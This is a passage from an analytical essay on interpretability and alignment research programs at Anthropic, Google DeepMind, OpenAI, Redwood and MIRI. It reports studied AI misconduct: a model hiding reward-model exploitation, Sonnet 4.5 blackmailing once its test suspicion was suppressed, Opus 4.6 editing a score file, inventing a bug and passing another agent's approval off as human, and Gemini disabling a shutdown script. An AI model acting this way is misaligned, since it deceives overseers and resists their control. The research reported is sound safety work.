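The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Its developers trained it to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The exercise tested whether auditors could discover this from the model's outputs alone or with access to its internals as well.

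According to Amodei, several teams succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability. This is evidence that interpretability is useful, because the teams had to find the problem for themselves. But his wording suggests that others succeeded without much help from it, so studying the model's internals may not have revealed anything that a good behavioural investigation would have missed. The exercise also involved only one model, and a real auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

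Attribution graphs later gave a more detailed picture of a model with this kind of objective. Asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "chocolate". Its features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected them to be active only when a bias was relevant. In the soup case, the path through these features was weak, and most of the push toward "chocolate" came directly from features for recipes and herbs. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

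The researchers learned from this how the objective worked, which would have been hard to work out from the answers. But they already knew what the objective was, so the study doesn't show that they could have found it this way.

### Reading words the model hasn't said

By July 2026 the team had a cheaper tool that answers a different question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer, they calculate

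*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

where *h*_ℓ,*t* is the model's list of numbers for token *t* at layer ℓ, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the final layer's list for the same token or a later one. The slope measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter what the model is about to say, now or further on. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects that are specific to one text. The researchers then multiply a layer's activations by *J*_ℓ and convert the result into a ranked list of words. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of slopes.

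In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model must say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the list before the model answers "8", although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer to "6".

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The lens therefore seems best suited to finding plans the model has to think through. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using these patterns.

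### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves because it suspects a test

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't.

Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from its activations. They then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

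| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Most of the model's written reasoning mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested, but researchers needed to use its internals to find out what it might do without that suspicion. The only obvious alternative is to write a scenario the model finds convincing, which gets harder as models improve. Of the uses discussed here, this is the clearest case of interpretability revealing a problem that the behavioural test had missed.

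The 7% figure is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real person, because removing 28 directions may have affected the model's thinking in other ways. The model still refused in the large majority of modified runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. But its perfect score on the ordinary test was clearly less reassuring than it looked.

### Audits of models before release

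Anthropic has also used interpretability when deciding whether a model is ready for release. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to cases from its audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In the Opus 4.5 case, an automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented articles claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and made up good news about interpretability instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the articles, so it had apparently recognized an attempt at manipulation. An auditor reading only the conversation could see that the answer was false, but would have had to guess why the model ignored the articles.

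The Opus 4.6 audit produced several cases of apparent dishonesty:

- Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.
- After failing to find a bug in some software, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as it changed its plan.
- It replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one without telling anyone. The lens showed "secret" just after the wrong result appeared.
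- It had a second AI agent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fraud" as it wrote the message.

In all of these cases, the misconduct was in the transcript. A careful reader would notice that the model had edited the score file, and the lens added evidence that the edit was deliberate. That can help auditors decide whether to treat an action as a mistake or as deception, and a word like "panic" might direct them to the right line of a long transcript. But it is a smaller contribution than finding a problem that nobody could have seen from the model's behaviour.

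### Known problems in unremarkable answers

The lens did better with models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and this had spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests and used the lens to look for words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. These words appeared often in the misbehaving model, even when nothing in the request involved cheating, and almost never in a normal one.

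This result is less clear because the developers trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat before letting it learn to cheat in practice, and the suspicious words were already common after the documents alone. Those words could be an early warning, which would be very useful. Or the lens could be partly detecting what a model has read about, in which case it would also flag an honest model that had studied cheating.

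The researchers also tried the lens on the model with a hidden objective involving reward-model biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared there for a comparison model without that objective. A simpler tool that doesn't correct for differences between layers found neither word.

These are impressive detections from unremarkable prompts, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant", and might not have considered them significant. The chocolate model would make a good blind test of the lens for auditors who hadn't heard of the model.

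The research also led to a new way of training models, which could be useful even if detection remains unreliable. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They later tested it, without asking it to reflect, on a case where an agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on them.

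### How close Anthropic is to the goal

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind assessed the 2026 paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, a set of responses that Anthropic had invited. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and wanted to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models.

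Nanda expected it to be most useful for suggesting explanations that an auditor hadn't considered. He didn't expect it to flag everything important, thought it would raise many false alarms, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation. He added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar" of reliability.

Anthropic can use interpretability to detect some problems, and it has made a lot of progress since the 2025 graphs. The company now applies these tools to its commercial models before release, and in the blackmail test they revealed something that the model's behaviour had concealed. But this isn't reliable detection of most problems, and I don't think more successes would be enough to demonstrate that. None of these studies measures how many problems the tools miss.

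A blind trial could measure this. Anthropic could train 100 models, give half of them hidden problems of many different kinds, and leave the rest alone. Two groups of auditors would have the same amount of time, one using only behavioural tests and the other also having access to the models' internals. If the group with access to internals found most of the problems, and clearly more than the other group, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had met its goal.

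The trial would also have to count false alarms, because serious problems are probably much rarer in practice than in a test set where half the models have one. Suppose auditors check 1,000 possible problems, of which 50 are real. A method that detects 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of the others would find 40 real problems and raise 95 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. That might be accurate enough for deciding what to investigate next, but a company couldn't delay a release over every warning.

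Planted problems may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, because deliberate training may leave a clearer trace. A fairer test would include serious problems that users and researchers discover after a model's release, and measure how many of them interpretability had revealed before release. Anthropic could start now, using its audit records for models it has already released.

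## Google DeepMind's retreat from full reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2021 Anthropic paper that read small transformers' rules directly from their weights. At Google DeepMind, he led a team that also aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team gave up that goal during 2025. Unlike MIRI when it ended its confidential program, the team published detailed experiments, so outsiders can judge whether the evidence supports the decision.

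### The investment in sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had used to rewrite a model's activations as a few readable features. Few researchers outside the large companies could afford to train a full set of them, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a ready-made set for Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights. The set covered every layer of two models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of a third with 27 billion, whereas earlier work on modern models had usually covered a single layer.

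The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored over 20 million gigabytes of activations.

Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no agreed way to judge a sparse autoencoder. The team mostly measured how accurately each one rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, because he couldn't tell from a better score whether the features were useful.

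### Detecting harmful intent

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against, so the team tested the method indirectly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders could ever help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible.

The DeepMind team chose the task of detecting whether a user wanted help with something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a jailbreak, text that got around the model's safeguards.

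The main competitor was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It calculates

*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the model's list of activations, and training on labelled examples sets *w* and *b*. A high score *s* means "harmful". The team's alternative was a sparse probe that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Smith and colleagues thought the sparse probe might beat the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features has less room to learn accidental patterns. To test this, they made the final test prompts different in kind from the training prompts. They didn't expect the sparse probe to win on familiar prompts, since the linear probe can use everything in the activations.

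| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four | Two others |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |

Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time, even when both were unlike its training data.

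The sparse autoencoders did worse in several ways:

- The best single feature couldn't separate even the training prompts properly.
- Around 20 features were enough to do nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt, but these probes were clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.
- Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.
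- A linear probe that read an original Gemma Scope autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of the real activations, scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered for generalizing.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, and they realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before the comparison. That probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders.

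Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the sparse probes did worse. The dictionaries might be missing the relevant concepts or representing them badly, which better autoencoders could fix. Or the model might not build "harmful intent" from a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't solve the problem.

### Why the team stopped

The team said this result alone wouldn't have changed its plans, but other researchers were getting similarly poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried probing on many different datasets, and sparse autoencoders rarely performed best. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, their informal account, describes how the autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a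 strong, simple method to compare them with.

Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, so the studies aren't fully independent. But researchers who had just spent a year building sparse autoencoders had good reason to want them to perform well.

The team set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being and suggested that the field had overinvested in them. It kept them as a tool and said it might return to this research if someone made real progress on their flaws.

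A later result supports the complaint about how researchers measured progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.

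These results are good evidence against using today's sparse autoencoders to detect a concept that people can already describe and label. They are much weaker evidence about using them to search for problems nobody has thought of, which was Anthropic's main reason for wanting a complete list of features. A linear probe can't do that search, because somebody has to choose the concept and label examples first. The harmful-intent test also didn't involve ARC's diamond problem, because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful.

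Nanda similarly considers sparse autoencoders pretty great for suggesting explanations that a researcher didn't expect, but says they perform worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows what to look for.

### Pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this experience into a general approach. For a project that starts from a known safety problem, it works roughly as follows:

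1. Pick a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they suspect a test. The team calls this a North Star.
2. Choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. One could take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to suppress its suspicion.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe. Develop something more complicated only if these fail.
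4. Stop if it isn't working. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise.

Researchers can also start from curiosity, but they should set a time limit and then look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found.

The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own work. Sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Most existing methods also struggled with models that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had begun to cheat, recognize tests and scheme a little, so researchers could now study behaviour that had been hypothetical. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two to five.

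Google DeepMind used simple methods to investigate apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of math problems on a computer that would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network. This explanation may not extend to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

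The team kept building sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced them for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, along with tools for tracing circuits. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first version. Other researchers can still use these tools, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on them.

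### What steering did for Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognized them as tests. Before releasing the model, Anthropic studied its suspicion that it was being tested, using a cruder method than the one in the J-lens experiment it published in 2026.

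Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test with those on a prompt that suggested a real user. It then subtracted the difference while the model worked:

*v* = *a*_test − *a*_real

*a*′ = *a* − *c* · *v*

Here *c* sets the strength of the change. This is called steering, and *v* is a steering vector. When the suspicion was partly suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

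Lindsey's team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, and the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although a year earlier Nanda's team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda concluded that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this task.

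He has a strong point about the tools, but the example gives less support to his advice on choosing projects. Lindsey says the work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but produced no blackmail. A researcher whose proxy task was to stop the model from mentioning tests could have picked one of those and wrongly concluded that Sonnet was safe. Lindsey's team found the more worrying result because it kept exploring.

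The DeepMind post also raises the possibility that such a vector contains something that itself causes bad behaviour. The team doubts this happened with Sonnet, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the vector changes.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by making the program print a few values. Each run gives a small, possibly misleading clue, while a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers will need something like a debugger to tell whether a model is scheming.

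He also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing which changes to the model would break it.

Gao argues that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see how much worse the model performs. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as plenty of room to improve, but it also suggests that full understanding is far off.

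Others defended curiosity-driven research more generally. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said what their theories would be good for before inventing them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a smaller example, in which the discovery of induction heads helped other researchers design better language models of a different type. That made AI more capable, not safer, but few people could have predicted the benefit when Anthropic was studying two-layer models. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already work that way.

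### OpenAI's sparse transformers

Gao's best evidence came from his team's work a few weeks earlier. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and accidental connections hide the important ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new models with far fewer connections from the start.

After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark.

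For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They "deleted" a part by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which showed that the model was relying on it.

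The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer calculates two signals for each token, one for whether it is a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, so the model can close the quotation with the same type of mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. If the model relies on this average, it should omit the second closing bracket when a list is long enough. The researchers found that this happened in the isolated circuit, in the whole model, and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is the kind of falsifiable prediction DeepMind called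 for in its post, and it came from reverse-engineering a network.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the largest language models have trillions. They don't expect sparse models like these ever to match the best ordinary ones. They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and only partly understood one of them.

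They suggest two ways around the inefficiency of readable models. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A sparse model that covered only one important subject, such as deception, might be practical to train. So far the bridges have handled only very simple tasks, and Nanda's team saw no sign that readable models would become efficient enough to use at the frontier.

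### Whether today's tasks favor the wrong methods

A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that proxy tasks might overrate prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling works well at getting current models to reveal secrets, but the commenter expects smarter models to notice that somebody else wrote those words. If so, researchers who choose methods by today's results will keep prefilling and may neglect a method that reads the model's internals, even if only that method would still work on smarter models. The commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick, then checking which methods still succeed.

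One of the post's authors agreed that such a model could test a specific prediction, but doubted that researchers would learn much by exploring it freely. He much preferred a real model that already showed the behaviour, as Sonnet did with tests.

*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the post, argues that the post never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The post does warn that this can happen, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It advises researchers to keep looking for such flaws and to test on different data. These checks should catch flaws that today's models can expose, but not flaws that appear only when a model is smart enough to exploit them.

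A commenter on Gao's post added that training a model against a detector rewards it for evading detection. Someone who understood the model more fully might be able to correct the cause of the problem instead of training the model until the detector stops flagging it.

The most direct reply to Gao also came from a commenter on his post. A capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could understand. Even answering one question completely would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. That is hard in practice because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate. The commenter asked why, if ambitious researchers settle for well-supported but incomplete answers, their work shouldn't be called pragmatic. The commenter still wanted some people to pursue ambitious work, because it seemed more likely to remain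 useful as AI changed.

Nanda's team also calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. The two sides disagree mainly about how many researchers should work on it. The negative results on sparse autoencoders can't settle this disagreement, because Gao's circuits don't use them. The stronger arguments against Gao's approach are the resources it requires and how little of any network people have explained so far.

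### New results in 2026

Both approaches had produced new results by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's J-lens would appeal to a pragmatist because it takes fairly little compute and isn't meant to explain the whole network. Blackmail appeared when Anthropic used it on Sonnet 4.5, which also makes it less likely that the earlier steering result was an accident of one vector.

The ambitious side made progress on a weakness that Gao had admitted. In December he wrote that connections picked at random from a sparse model were usually much harder to understand than those in the circuits his team had selected. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), published in July, examined weights one at a time, including those in a coding model from Gao's project. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than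 in ordinary models. If this result holds up, researchers may be able to read parts of a sparse network without first choosing a task. But the models were small, and the result doesn't reduce the compute needed for sparse training.

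## How organizations decided that a bet had failed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders after a simpler method outperformed them on a task the team had chosen. MIRI stopped its confidential program because the two people leading it no longer had enough hope in it. Both groups were disappointed with their results, but outsiders can learn much more about the underlying idea from DeepMind's decision than from MIRI's.

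### What each ground for stopping shows

When ARC described a world in which a training strategy would produce a dishonest reporter, it knew the strategy couldn't work in every case, however well somebody carried it out. But these counterexamples ruled out only the strategies that people had proposed, so ARC hadn't shown that its original problem was unsolvable when it moved on to explaining networks.

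Defeat by a simpler method is good evidence too, but only about the task in the comparison, which for DeepMind was recognizing harmful requests.

A decision to stop because progress is too slow depends on a forecast of when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, as well as on the research. Suppose a program needs 15 more years. A director who expects smarter-than-human AI in 10 years should probably close the program, and one who expects it in 30 should probably continue, even if they agree about every result so far. If the forecast changes, the decision may need to change too.

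Leaders who lose hope in a bet may be right, since they usually know the work best, but other people can't check that feeling. Their judgement can also depend on how they work. In 2020 MIRI moved many of its researchers to quieter, more rural places because of the pandemic. It found that they got feedback faster and changed direction more often, and it called leaving the 2017 program the biggest of these changes. With different working habits, MIRI might have reached the same conclusion a year or two earlier.

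Losing staff or money says almost nothing about whether an idea is sound. It can still end a program, as it did at OpenAI.

### Redwood's injury classifier

The nonprofit Redwood Research began its first alignment project, which Christiano had proposed, in mid-2021. Redwood wanted to build a system so reliable that nobody could find a case where it failed. It used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

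In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe a task in which a language model had to add one sentence to three sentences of fan fiction without injuring any of the characters. An injury stood in for a catastrophe. One network wrote possible sentences, and a second, the classifier, scored how likely each was to describe an injury. Redwood blocked every sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

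Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased these into thousands more. Later, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Redwood trained a new classifier after each round of attacks.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
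|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The random test used about 100,000 story snippets, of which 2.4% contained an injury. The original classifier would have let through only two injuries among roughly 73,000 snippets. Adversarial training didn't improve on this, but with so few failures, the test was too small to detect a modest improvement.

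Attackers needed about twice as long to beat Redwood's final classifier, which was progress against these particular attacks. But Redwood had hoped for a system that nobody could beat, and a contractor with the tool could still beat this one in under half an hour. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes producing a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

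Redwood's first public account made the project sound more successful than it was. The team later acknowledged this and regretted misleading people. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, recalls feeling that Redwood had to appear strong because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. He now thinks Redwood should have specialized in being accurate and attracted people who cared about that.

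The team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because it had made too many mistakes:

- The small classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it called more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted attacks harmless, although most of them described injuries.
- Redwood had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries. The training data contained few blatant ones like the exploding eyes.
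- Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so they could keep repeating tricks that worked.

The task was also a poor stand-in for a catastrophe. A classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence. A larger model would have avoided many such mistakes, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment from the improvement. The disasters that worried Redwood, such as a model hacking a data center and feeding its operators false information, take skill.

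Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a computer could score, expecting to learn faster from them, and later largely dropped this line of work. Shlegeris wishes Redwood had assumed its first attempt would go badly and begun with a one-month project.

### Redwood's test for interpretability

In late 2021, while the injury project still seemed to be going well, Redwood made interpretability its other main line of research. Interpretability researchers usually tested an explanation of a network with whatever experiment seemed suitable. Redwood wanted a general test that would give any explanation a single score.

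The test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) swaps activations between inputs:

1. Write down what each important part of the network supposedly calculates.
2. Run the network on an input. Replace each important part's activation with one from another input for which the supposed calculation gives the same result.
3. Replace the activations of the supposedly unimportant parts with ones from random inputs.
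4. Repeat this many times and measure how much worse the network performs.

Suppose researchers think one part of a network checks whether the first number in its input is above 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so swapping that part's activations between them should make no difference. If the network's answers get worse, the researchers' explanation is wrong or incomplete.

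For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood calculated the score as

(*L*_shuffled − *L*_swapped) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_normal)

where *L*_normal is the model's usual loss, *L*_swapped its loss after the swaps, and *L*_shuffled its loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers at random. With losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.1, for example, the score would be 80%. Redwood's explanations of this model scored between 72% and 88%, and the most detailed one scored lowest.

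The result for induction heads was more troubling, because a simple version of the usual explanation recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Redwood raised this to 86% by letting the head compare three tokens instead of one, adding more routes for information, and treating three heads in the first layer as special cases.

Redwood was excited about causal scrubbing when it published these scores, and expected to use the method heavily in future interpretability work. A few months later it gave up interpretability. Redwood had never said what score would be good enough, so the 86% could be read as progress or as a sign that the simple explanation was mostly wrong.

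Shlegeris later took the second view and described negative results about interpretability as the work's core contribution. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside any non-toy model. A commenter replied that some explanations of very small models, such as one that does modular arithmetic, had held up quite well under similar tests.

Causal scrubbing is more convincing when it rejects an explanation than when it supports one. If two features always occur together in the data, for instance, it can't show which of them a part of the network detects. It can also give a good score to an explanation that omits a mechanism working against the main one.

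Other research at Redwood supported the same conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it mattered a lot to the models' predictions, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviour that was easy to explain. He found a messy set of small rules and corrections, and saw no obvious way to reproduce their combined effect except by training another model. He never published most of this work.

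In December 2022 Shlegeris reconsidered what interpretability was for. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt went through specific safety problems, they usually found an easier approach that didn't require human-readable explanations. Shlegeris also came to think Redwood was better at working out what to do with limited time and a reckless AI company than at ambitious attempts to solve everything. Redwood has since concentrated on ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm even if the systems are trying to.

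### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

Their core subproblem was building an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person. If they could align that system, they could run it on huge amounts of computing power and have it work out how to align smarter ones. They planned to use AI to help people judge work that was too difficult for them to judge alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

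OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over the four years. That amount would be a smaller share of the company's total as it acquired more. OpenAI also set no schedule, so the team might get an equal amount each year or very little until the end.

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. It trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems smarter than themselves. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but not as well as it could with correct labels. The method worked much less well for training a reward model.

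Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. OpenAI closed the team within days of the departures and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

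The plan had run for 10 of its 48 months. Nobody had built an automated alignment researcher, tried to align one, or found a reason it couldn't be done. Leike, one of the people who knew the plan best, joined Anthropic that month to continue similar work, so he evidently hadn't given up on the idea.

The closure is evidence only about how far a research team can rely on a company's promise of resources. The team had no published schedule that outsiders could have used after six months to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

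### The decisions compared

Anthropic's interpretability program and ARC's work on explanations aren't in this table because neither organization has stopped.

| Bet | Test stated in advance | Evidence used | Who decided | Time from start to decision | What was kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, agent foundations | None published | Doubt that significant results would come in time | MIRI's leaders | About 11 years | Published theory, which the team continued independently |
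| MIRI, confidential program | None published | Slow progress and lost hope | Soares and Yudkowsky | About 3 years | Some ideas and rescue attempts, unpublished |
| ARC, training strategies for ELK | No counterexample | A run of counterexamples | ARC's researchers | About a year | The problem statement |
| Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders | Help with a practical task | A linear probe did better, and other groups had poor results | The interpretability team | Over a year | The autoencoders, as tools |
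| Redwood, adversarial training | No failures that the team could find | Blatant failures remained | The project team | About a year | Attack tools and lessons about method |
| Redwood, interpretability | A score, but no pass mark | Low scores, messy models and easier alternatives | Shlegeris and Greenblatt | About a year | Causal scrubbing and a preference for simple methods |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | A goal for 2027 | None against the idea | OpenAI, after both leaders left | 10 months | Published experiments and some staff |

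In every case except OpenAI's, the people who decided whether the bet had failed had also led or done the research. They understood it better than anyone else, but they were judging their own work.

### A failed idea or failed execution

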